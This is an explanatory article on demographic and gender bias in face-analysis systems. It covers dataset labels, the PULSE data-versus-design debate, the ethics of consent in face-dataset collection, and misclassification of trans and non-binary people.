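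In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that process both images and sound. On pictures from a set of videos of volunteers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men, while Google's smaller Gemma 3n correctly labelled 99.2% of women and 98.3% of men. Each group had 120 pictures, so Gemini made seven errors on women and one on men, and small differences in these percentages mean little. Results can also vary greatly between picture sets. Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 95.4% of the time on this set and 48.8% on a later set of the same kind.

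### Labels that equal counts leave unchanged

Balancing the number of women and men in a dataset does not change how people labelled them. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, May 2026) audits the 202,599 pictures in that set, each of which has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Attractive". Park and He grouped labels that tend to occur together into seven bundles, assigned each picture to the bundle it matched best and compared how often women and men were labelled attractive.

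In the bundle with youth, makeup and smiling, annotators had labelled 75% of women and 28% of men attractive. In the bundle with grey hair, facial hair and a double chin, they had labelled 6% of women and 10% of men attractive. Looking older or more masculine was therefore associated with a much larger drop in attractiveness labels for women than for men. The second bundle included few women, so the estimate for them is imprecise, and they may have differed from the men in other ways.

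A model trained on these labels would learn a harsher standard for women even if the set had equal numbers of women and men. Park and He therefore warn that rebalancing the set may leave such patterns unexamined.

They did not check whether the "Male" labels were correct, but their figures are relevant to gender classification. The correlation between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" is −0.79, where −1 would mean that lipstick perfectly separated women from men. A gender classifier trained on CelebA can therefore get most of its answers right by detecting lipstick. Including equal numbers of women and men would not remove this shortcut.

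## The dispute over whether bias is only a data problem

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. In June 2020 a Twitter user tried it on a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a White man. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and made Muhammad Ali White. One professor tweeted that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI. A reply from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, started a long public argument (Synced, 2020).

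LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE relied on a network trained on FFHQ, a set of Flickr photographs mainly of White people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the 2018 audit and then a researcher at Google, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial she had given and asked him to listen to researchers from marginalised communities. In the posts quoted in Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020), Gebru objects to treating the dataset as the whole problem but does not deny that it affected PULSE.

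LeCun replied that he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the network's architecture, the objective it is trained on, and the way people use it. But he maintained that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. He also called data the primary source of bias in modern systems generally, because deep networks learn their own features from raw pixels instead of using features designed by engineers. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that this position takes responsibility away from the people who design algorithms, and another researcher pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice.

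The argument mixed up three claims: that data contributes to bias, that data is the only cause, and that changing the data is the best remedy. Nobody in the exchange denied the first. Many readers took LeCun to mean the second. He denied this, but he did defend the third. Each claim needs different evidence. If a gap changes when only the design changes, data is not the only cause, but the best remedy also depends on costs and on what a developer can change.

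### How PULSE fills in a face

A picture of 16 by 16 pixels does not contain enough information to identify a face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that looks for any realistic face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk, without trying to recover the original.

The faces come from StyleGAN, the predecessor of the network that the Amazon team used to make its synthetic faces. PULSE starts with a random list of numbers, generates a face from it, shrinks the face and measures how much the result differs from the blurred input. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times in about five seconds. It always keeps the numbers within the range where StyleGAN produces realistic faces.

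The training data affects which faces StyleGAN produces easily. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated looked White and 10.1% looked Black. The designers chose the generator, the limits on the search and the rule that any matching face is acceptable.

After the Obama picture, the team tested several explanations. Neither changing the limits on the search nor starting from many more random points had any apparent effect. Loosening the limits further might have allowed more varied faces, but it mostly produced unrealistic ones. In a FairFace sample, PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of White people and at least 87% of every other group. Searches failed more often for White people than for any group except Black people, so failed searches do not explain a preference for White faces. The team concluded that the bias probably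 came from StyleGAN. This supports LeCun, but StyleGAN's design may also contribute to the bias. Menon and colleagues note that generators of this type may exaggerate a skew in their training data.

One reply to LeCun was that the choice of loss function matters even with data on the whole US population. In its example, minimising squared error would make almost everyone look White, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black. This is probably the wrong way round. Suppose that three of four possible faces have a brightness of 200 at some pixel and the fourth has 100. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 175, and absolute error at the median, 200, which does not reflect the minority face at all. The broader point still holds, because the two loss functions give different results from the same data.

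### The same data with a different search

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the effects of data and design separately, using cats and dogs. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that it shows a dog is still:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

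A program that always returns the more likely animal will therefore return a dog. The researchers' alternative, posterior sampling, picks an animal at random according to the probabilities, so it would return a dog two-thirds of the time and a cat the rest of the time.

They trained StyleGAN2 once on 20% cats and once on 80% cats, and tested both methods on pictures in the same proportions, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

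| Training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

When the proportions in the training data were reversed, PULSE's errors reversed too, much as LeCun had predicted would happen with training pictures from Senegal. But when cats made up 20% of the training data, changing only the method cut the error rate for cats from 81% to 56%, so the data was not the only cause. That change also raised the total number of errors from 111 to 129.

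Posterior sampling makes about as many errors on the minority as on the majority, so the minority, being smaller, still has a higher error rate. Jalal and colleagues prove that, with two groups, weighting both equally in the generator and then sampling would equalise the rates. This method combines LeCun's remedy with a change of design.

### Hooker's case against blaming data alone

Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argues in her 2021 essay *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model does more than reflect the bias in its data, because some design choices do more harm than others. Her examples include compression, privacy protection and the length of training. She doubts that work on the data alone can solve the problem, because real data is messy and developers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble.

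Developers compress a network to run it on a phone, for example by pruning, which removes most of its weights. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examines pruning in networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives error rates in per cent, with those for the pruned networks calculated from the reported relative changes.

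| Error | Men, full | Men, pruned | Women, full | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hair labelled blond | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7 | 67.9 | 19.1 | 26.8 |
| All errors | 2.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 8.9 |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate rose by half for men and by 6% for women. But the increase in missed blond hair was larger for women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The evidence of unequal harm is clearer by age, with total errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that uncompressed networks trained on CelebA can also exaggerate a skew.

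The mechanism is clearer in differentially private training, which limits how much any one picture can influence the finished network and so makes it harder for outsiders to extract information about the people in the training set. During training, each picture produces a correction to the network's weights. The private version shortens every correction that exceeds a set length and adds random noise. Pictures from a rare group tend to produce longer corrections, because the network has not yet learned to handle them, so the shortening removes more from their corrections.

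Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Training with differential privacy reduced its accuracy more on the darker faces. The two groups came from different datasets, so scarcity may not be the whole reason. Their test on handwritten digits avoids this problem. They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the average correction had a length of 12 for the 8s and under 3 for the common digits. Private training limits the length of each correction. With a limit of 1, a correction of length 12 keeps a twelfth of its length and one of length 3 keeps a third. Accuracy on the 8s was 97% with ordinary training and 77% with private training. On the 2s, which were still common, it was 99% and 98%.

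Training length can matter for a similar reason. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so a developer who ends training early to save money may do so before the network has learned the rare ones.

The strongest reply to Hooker is that without the skew in the data there might be nothing to amplify. In the digit test, the private network apparently reached 97.5% accuracy overall before the researchers removed most of the 8s. Neither the scarcity of 8s nor the privacy training did much damage alone, but together they did a lot. It makes little sense to ask which was the real cause, because either adding more 8s or dropping the privacy training would probably have solved the problem.

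### Amplification on balanced images

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, looked for bias amplification in data they had balanced by removing pictures until each label appeared about equally often with women and with men. Their networks named the objects in one collection of photographs of people and the activities in another, but did not analyse faces.

They then trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. With the correct labels for the balanced pictures, it was right 53% of the time for objects and 54% for activities, close to the 50% expected by chance. With the first network's output, it was right 63% and 75% of the time. To measure amplification, the team took the score from the network's output and subtracted the score from correct labels with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the network. Amplification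 was 10.4 points for objects and 21.6 for activities, slightly more than without balancing (9.9 and 20.5).

Part of this difference may come from how it was measured. The guessing program received yes-or-no labels in one case and the network's detailed scores in the other, and detailed scores can reveal gender even when every label is correct. The result therefore does not show that the network mislabelled women more often.

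Wang and colleagues suggest that the network used unlabelled features of the pictures. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a network may treat a child as a sign of cooking even when equal numbers of women and men cook. Because this pattern is also in the data, the experiment is good evidence that balanced numbers are not enough, but much weaker evidence that the cause lies outside the data.

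The team had more success when it changed the training. It trained a second network to detect gender from the first one's internal numbers, and trained the first to prevent this. On the unbalanced pictures, amplification fell to 4.6 points for objects and 6.6 for activities, with a small loss of accuracy. When the team also balanced the pictures, amplification was lowest, at 2.5 and 4.6 points, but accuracy fell much further, partly because fewer pictures were left. This method cannot help a gender classifier, which has to detect gender, and removing such information from face-matching networks often makes them less accurate.

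### Different networks, same faces

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), Dooley and colleagues tested how network design affects bias in face matching by keeping the faces the same and changing the network. They first compared many existing networks under different training settings, then had a program search for new combinations of architecture and settings with a low error rate and a small difference between women and men. On CelebA and VGGFace2, the search found networks with lower error and a smaller gender gap than the other accurate networks they tested. The researchers concluded that bias is inherent in architectures. Their results show that the choice of architecture changes the gender gap, but they cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the faces, because the experiment never varied them.

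More recent results point the same way for ethnicity. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports tests of matching networks trained on 1.3 million pictures balanced across four ethnic groups. It measures inequality in false matches on a scale from 0, where every group has the same rate, to 1, where one group has all the false matches. On VGGFace2's test pictures, a standard network scored 0.79. A deeper one trained on the same faces recognised slightly more people but was less equal, scoring 0.87.

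The team's method adds a second loss. For each picture, it finds the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same ethnic group and pushes them further away. These are the pairs most likely to become false matches. The score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for the standard network and from 0.87 to 0.80 for the deeper one.

On another test set, the standard network's score improved from 0.64 to 0.58, but this probably means very little. Scores on that set change in steps of about 0.06, as they would with only about 11 false matches in total, so the improvement could come from a single false match moving from one group to another.

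The composition of the data also mattered. On a third test set, the standard network scored 0.44 after training on the balanced faces and 0.82 after training on a larger, unbalanced set, but failures to recognise people were more equal with the unbalanced set.

Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* that the distribution of the training data does not explain bias in programs that detect computer-generated faces. They generated faces with every combination of 25 attributes, such as hair colour, age and gender, and measured how each attribute changed the detection rate. For four detectors trained on the same dataset, they compared these effects with how common each attribute was in the training data. The table gives the correlations for faces from two generators.

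| Faces from | Xception | UIA | CNN-LSTM | CapsuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.03 | −0.16 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion | −0.93 | −0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Lamsaf and colleagues report no strong positive correlation and conclude that architecture and training methods may be responsible instead. But the correlations of −0.93 and −0.81 are strong, and they mean that these two detectors did worse on fakes with common attributes, the opposite of what a simple shortage of training examples would cause. The detectors may have learned to treat an attribute common among the real faces in training as a sign that a face was real, which would still be an effect of the data. Detectors trained on the same dataset had largely different biases, which is better evidence that design matters, though chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

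### Is data the easiest thing to change?

These experiments rule out data as the only cause of bias, but LeCun's argument that changing the data is the best remedy does not require data to be the only cause. Some changes take little effort, since a developer can show the network pictures of a rare group more often, or give them more weight, without collecting new ones. Suitable new pictures also closed the gap between women and men in one of the experiments on gender classifiers.

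Other developers have less control over their data. The PULSE team used an already trained generator, so a new search method would have been easier than collecting faces and training a new StyleGAN. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that developers using private training cannot simply duplicate a rare group's examples or give them extra weight, because the privacy guarantee would no longer hold. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, a commentary that draws on Hooker's essay, adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often unobtainable because records about people reflect existing inequalities. Hooker recommends design changes partly because they can be less work than comprehensive data collection.

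Developers who change a system's design still need a way to find out who is affected. Hooker and colleagues suggest having people inspect the pictures on which compressed and full networks disagree, which requires no labels for gender or age. These pictures tend to be difficult and include a disproportionate number with rare attributes. However, developers need test pictures with gender labels to confirm that a change has reduced a gender gap.

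### Separate thresholds for each group

Separate thresholds for men and women can equalise one kind of error without new training data or retraining. In the earlier example of a matching system, the threshold was four standard deviations above the average score for pairs of different men, and pairs of different women scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on average. Raising the threshold for women to 4.4 would give both sexes the same false match rate.

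Separate thresholds do not make the system better at telling people apart, and they may make its rates of missed matches less equal. If pairs of pictures of the same person average six standard deviations on this scale for both sexes, a system with a single threshold misses 2.3% of matches for both men and women. The higher threshold for women raises their rate to 5.5%.

To use a separate threshold for each group, the system also has to identify which group a person belongs to. A passport usually lists the holder's sex, but a still from a security camera does not, so the system would have to infer it with a classifier that makes its own mistakes. People of mixed ancestry may fit no group, and an impostor could try to pass as a member of the group with the lowest threshold. A gender classifier cannot use separate thresholds for women and men, since gender is what it predicts. It could use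 separate thresholds for lighter and darker skin if it could measure skin tone reliably.

The legal risks of using different thresholds for different groups vary by country and use. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. It is not clear that a face check at an office door counts as such a test, but the ban shows that separate cut-offs can be unlawful even when they are well intended. In the European Union, data protection law allows organisations to process data revealing racial or ethnic origin only under specific exceptions, so a system that estimates ethnicity to choose a threshold may need one. A single threshold also carries legal risk, because European law can treat a uniform rule as indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

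## Collecting more diverse faces: IBM, Google and Sony

Developers who want to fix their training data need pictures of the kinds of people it lacks. In 2019 IBM released a set of about a million faces from Flickr without asking the people in them, and Google used contractors who offered gift cards for face scans. Sony later paid people for photographs and let them withdraw, but it collected only about 10,000 pictures and forbids most training on them.

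### IBM's million Flickr faces

According to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in January 2019, the month the second audit of its gender classifier appeared, and cited the first audit when it did. The team began with a public collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and kept only those with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a picture without paying. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) explain in *Diversity in Faces* that they then discarded grey or blurred pictures, small faces and faces turned away from the camera, leaving about 970,000 faces.

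Software measured each face's symmetry, skin colour, distances between facial landmarks and other features, using methods from the research literature. Both software and human annotators estimated age and gender.

Despite the dataset's name, the team did not select faces for diversity, so the mix of people is roughly the same as in the source Flickr photographs. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is not fully balanced. They wanted to work out how to measure diversity first, and argued that age, gender and skin colour are not enough to do so.

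Their measurements don't show how diverse the set is. The team sorted each facial distance and ratio into six bins, and nearly all got an evenness score of about 0.99, where 1 means every bin holds the same number of faces. Such uniform scores suggest that the team chose the bin boundaries to make the counts about equal. If so, a set of only White men could have scored just as well.

Human annotators labelled about half the faces female and half male, but the software's gender scores, which ran from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27. A well-calibrated classifier would have averaged about 0.5, so this one was probably biased towards one sex.

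### A licence from the photographer

In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. The photographers had licensed their pictures for copying, but they could not consent on behalf of the people in them. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that many photographers had not imagined this use. IBM replied that the dataset was for research, not commercial purposes.

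IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to send links to the pictures and had no easy way to find out which ones IBM had used. Raicu's ethics case study, *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, recounts that removal also did not affect copies IBM had already shared, and that about 250 organisations had asked for access.

Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that obtained IBM's set. They downloaded it to see whether it would help make their face-recognition products more diverse, and both decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). They considered it for their products even though IBM had described it as a research resource, and there is little sign that it made those products fairer.

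In January 2020 Illinois residents began suing IBM and companies that had obtained the dataset. Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of facial geometry, and lets people sue over violations. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs, but a judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports.

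The case against IBM later ended by agreement. Microsoft and Amazon won theirs in October 2022 because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois and because they had not used the dataset to improve their technology (Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* summarises the rulings). A judge dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint. They settled with Google in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. None of these cases produced a final ruling on whether IBM needed consent from the people whose faces it measured.

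### Google's five-dollar face scans

Google wanted its Pixel 4 phone to unlock when it recognised its owner's face. According to Android Authority, Google said it collected a wide range of faces for fairness and security. The security reason is sound, because if software confuses darker-skinned women with one another more often, a stranger is more likely to be able to unlock their phones.

In October 2019 the New York Daily News described how the staffing firm Randstad had collected the scans. Its temporary workers looked for people with darker skin and offered them $5 gift cards. They approached students, people attending the BET Awards and homeless people, many of whom later said they had not known what they were signing, according to Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019).

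Former workers said they had pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it and had called the scan a "selfie game" (account reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*, 2019). One also said supervisors had told them to deny that the phone was recording video (Vice, *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*).

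Accounts of Google's role differ. Fortune reports that some workers blamed Google managers for the instruction to target homeless people, who were supposedly less likely to talk to the media. But a former worker cited in TheGrio's *Black homeless people in Atlanta targeted to improve Google’s facial-recognition software* (2019) said no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on Black homeless people in Atlanta.

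Google suspended the collection and investigated. It later said that the contractor had committed violations and that Google was changing how it gathered such data, according to WTSP, a Florida television station.

Google asked people for signatures and paid them, which IBM had not done, but a signature is little evidence of consent if the person thinks they are playing a game. Searching for one skin tone also made it tempting to approach people who badly needed the $5 payment.

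### Sony's benchmark

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. Xiang and colleagues, who built it, report that about 45% of it comes from Africa and 4% from Europe, whereas most of the pictures in several older sets come from Europe and North America.

Sony hired outside companies to recruit people online, and everyone pictured had to sign a consent form. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time the work took, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that.

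Participants in Sony's dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then replaces their pictures and issues a new version. It keeps a record of who has downloaded the dataset, so it can email every user asking them to delete the old version. But Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, note that withdrawal cannot undo publications or software already based on the pictures.

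Participants reported their own age, ancestry, skin tone and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph as the 2018 auditors had. Sony asked for pronouns because people tend to share them more publicly than their gender identity. Their answers form 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures each. In a group of nine pictures, one extra error raises the error rate by 11 percentage points, so the benchmark measures error rates much more reliably for broad groups than for narrow ones.

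The rules on consent also affected who could take part. Sony excluded residents of Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, presumably because of state privacy laws like the one behind the suit against IBM. It also excluded people who failed a short English test, since all the project materials were in English.

Paying for pictures attracted fraud. Sony removed 3,848 pictures, some of which also appeared elsewhere online, because it suspected that the people in them had not submitted them. The suspect pictures were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people. Older people were hard to recruit, so the companies paid more for pictures of them, which Xiang and colleagues think may have encouraged cheating. The team then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people, found 14 online and removed them too. A similar rate among the people it did not check would mean about 55 more.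 People whose pictures are online may still have submitted them, but Sony cannot guarantee that everyone in the set consented, even though it built the set around consent.

### Thousands of pictures or millions

The table compares the sizes of datasets collected from the web with those of datasets whose subjects agreed to take part. Casual Conversations is a pair of video datasets from Meta.

| Set | Pictures or video frames | Subjects' consent |
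|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 8.2 million | No |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | No |
| Diversity in Faces | 0.97 million | No |
| Casual Conversations, first version | 45,186 | Yes |
| Casual Conversations, second version | 26,467 | Yes |
| Sony's benchmark | 10,318 | Yes |

Sony paid the recruiting companies about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each. It kept little more than a third of them. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone eliminated 5,855. Each picture in the finished set cost about $30, or about $74 including the $450,000 spent on checks, legal services and a data platform. Neither figure includes the cost of work by 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

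At $30 a picture, collecting 5.8 million pictures, the number used in the face-matching experiments, would cost about $170 million, which a large technology company could afford but a university group could not. With six pictures per person, as in Sony's set, it would also require nearly a million participants. A bigger project might lower the price per picture by taking more pictures of each person and labelling them in less detail.

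Pictures collected with consent also tend to be less varied. Sony's participants usually stand close to the camera and near the middle of the picture, and on many tasks software did better on these pictures than on web photographs. Software may therefore make more errors on everyday pictures than its results on Sony's benchmark suggest.

Sony's terms do not allow developers to train face software on the set, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid users to infer the gender or ethnicity of the people pictured. Read literally, this would rule out repeating the 2018 audit with these pictures, though Sony's own team used them to test how a general image-and-text model labels gender.

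### What the benchmark revealed about gender gaps

The detailed labels help trace gaps to possible causes. Matching was less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, apparently because their hairstyles varied. Xiang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers improve how matching software handles changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more faces from particular groups.

The gap was reversed in face detection, where results were better for people who use "she/her". For RetinaFace, one of the detectors, a lack of visible hair was a significant factor. Among people who use "he/him" it often meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect, while among people who use "she/her" it usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

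CLIP, the image-and-text model, often mislabelled the gender of people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, misgendered people who use "she/her" about five times as often as it did people who use "he/him".

These comparisons involve different people, so another factor associated with hairstyle could explain part of the results. But the results agree with the earlier experiments in which researchers changed or matched hair.

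### Can synthetic faces fill the gap?

Merler and colleagues suggested that image generators could supply the faces a training set lacks. Early synthetic sets were much less effective for training than real photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, reports that training on one such set, SynFace, gave an average accuracy of 74.75% in face-matching tests where guessing would be right half the time, against 94.79% for a set of real web photographs. Newer synthetic sets have narrowed the gap. In some tests in recent competitions, training only on synthetic faces gave slightly lower accuracy than training on real ones, and the survey reports that it has clear advantages in reducing demographic bias.

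The evidence on gender is less encouraging. The 2025 comparison discussed earlier generally found less gender bias after training on real faces than on generated ones. Generators also have trouble with hairstyles and features that were rare in their own training photographs, and generating equal numbers of women and men doesn't fix this.

Synthetic faces don't avoid the consent problem either, because generators learn from photographs of real people. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) calls for training generators only on pictures collected with consent, and for research into creating faces without real data. It also calls for studies of whether someone could recover the original photographs from the synthetic ones. A developer could train a generator on a small set of consented pictures and produce millions of faces, but the set may not contain enough variety for the generator to learn. Developers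 would still need pictures of real people to check whether the finished system treats women and men alike.

### More accuracy, more surveillance?

Some critics object to the goal itself, arguing that police have less reason to use face matching on people with darker skin if it works badly on them, and that better training data removes this obstacle. A critic interviewed by Quartz called facial recognition "a particularly dangerous technology" because police could easily use it against communities of colour. The Next Web (2019) warned that others could use a database like Google's to build systems for tracking Black people. Xiang and colleagues mention the concern that collecting more pictures of marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility".

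The usual reply is that a group also suffers when software makes mistakes about its members. A missed match may let someone avoid being identified, but a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Poor accuracy also does not reliably stop police from using the software. British police chiefs went back to a lower match threshold after learning that it produced far more false positives for Black women than for White women.

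But the number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If an update halved the share of searches that return the wrong person, and police responded by running three times as many searches, the number of wrong results would rise by half. Greater accuracy also does not resolve objections to correct matches, for example when police use them to identify people at a peaceful protest.

Who benefits from better recognition depends on the system's purpose. On a woman's own phone, it protects her from strangers. In a police search, it mainly helps the police, though it also protects people they might wrongly suspect. Sony tries to separate these uses by forbidding anyone to evaluate law-enforcement tools with its benchmark. This keeps participants' faces from helping to improve police software, but it also prevents independent testers from using them to check that software for bias. Those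 testers have to find their own volunteers, as NPL did.

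## Transgender users and the withdrawal of gender labels

Training on more pictures can make a gender classifier better at choosing between "female" and "male", but for some people neither label is correct. Transgender (trans) people have a gender that differs from the sex on record at their birth, while cisgender people have one that matches it. One of the two labels fits the many trans people who are women or men, but neither fits non-binary people, who are not simply one or the other. Critics also object that classifiers assign gender by appearance, which need not match the gender a person lives as, and conclude that no dataset can repair such a system.

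### How research papers defined gender

Os Keyes, a trans researcher at the University of Washington, made the fullest early statement of the objection. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on gender recognition published in seven leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017. The table gives the percentage of papers that relied on each assumption.

| Assumption | Papers focused on gender | Papers using gender as a test case | All |
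|---|---|---|---|
| There are two genders | 92.9 | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| Gender cannot change | 71.4 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| Gender shows in the body | 82.1 | 40.0 | 60.3 |

The first row is the most reliable, because it is easy to see whether a paper uses only two labels. The second row took more interpretation. One paper counted because its authors suspected that a face labelled female was "a man in a wig", and another because it listed gender with age and race as biological traits. Most of the papers that did not count never discussed the question.

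Keyes also read 12 papers that used gender classifiers to study people, mostly on social networks. None mentioned trans people or the limits of having two labels. One compared the software's labels with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. The software labelled 82% of users who called themselves a "girl", "wife" or "mother" as female, and 86% of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad" as male. Some mismatches may come from profile pictures of somebody else.

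Keyes accepts that researchers have built classifiers with trans people in the training data. But such a system still needs a fixed list of labels, and no list could cover every non-binary gender. It also assigns people a gender from outside, whereas for trans people self-knowledge takes precedence over what others assume. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

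Whether a gender label is accurate can depend on whether it describes a person's appearance or their gender. If "female" means only that most people would take the person for a woman, a classifier that applies it to a trans man can be right about his appearance but wrong about his gender. The annotators in the 2018 audit also labelled gender partly by appearance. But a customer who uses the label to decide how to address someone, or which room they may enter, treats it as the person's gender. Keyes cites proposals for systems that would alert a guard when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a toilet, and warns that this could expose trans people to violence.

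Gender recognition can disadvantage women even when it is meant to benefit them. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount on International Women's Day. A woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay more.

### Four classifiers on Instagram photographs

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how often commercial services misclassified people's gender. Of the ten services they first examined, eight returned a gender, always as one of two values. Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and used the words "masculine" and "feminine".

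The researchers then tested Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that users had put on their own posts. Each photograph showed one clear, unfiltered face. The study also included Google, which offered only general image labels and had no gender classifier to score. The researchers left out Face++ because the company reserved the right to use customers' photographs in its own research.

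The table gives the percentage of photographs that each service labelled correctly.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

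The researchers assigned the zeros rather than measuring them, because no available label could have been correct. *Fairness through Feedback* reports that the services were "completely unable to classify non-binary genders", which is true by definition.

The four services together made 413 errors on trans men and 33 on the men in the #man group. The men in the #man group were probably mostly cisgender, but the researchers did not check, and some trans men may well use #man. If some did, the true difference between cisgender and trans men could be slightly larger. But people who tag a photograph #transman have chosen to say publicly that they are trans, and some may have been early in their transition, so they may not look like trans men in general. Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is also uncertain, because the paper lists only 100 photographs for it instead of 350.

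Scheuerman and colleagues, who had not seen any of the training data, suggest that it probably contained too narrow a range of men and either no trans people or only those who looked much like cisgender people. The threshold may explain some of the differences between services. Amazon was 29 percentage points more accurate on trans women than on trans men, while Clarifai was about equally accurate on both. Yet their average accuracy over the two groups was nearly the same, at 76.2% for Amazon and 76.7% for Clarifai. Amazon's classifier seems to have leaned towards "female", and a different threshold would have moved some of its errors from trans men to trans women.

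### Errors that more data cannot remove

The study shows two different faults. The services gave many trans women and men the wrong label when a correct one existed, and they had no correct label to give non-binary people. More training data might reduce the wrong labels, but it cannot supply a missing one. That sets a limit:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of people for whom no label is correct

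In the Instagram set, three of the seven groups had no correct label, so even a perfect classifier would have scored only 57.1%. The four services averaged 88.4% on the other groups, which means they labelled 50.5% of the whole set correctly. Better training could have added at most 6.6 points. The limit was this low because the groups were equal in size. If 1% of a product's users were non-binary, the limit would be 99%, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

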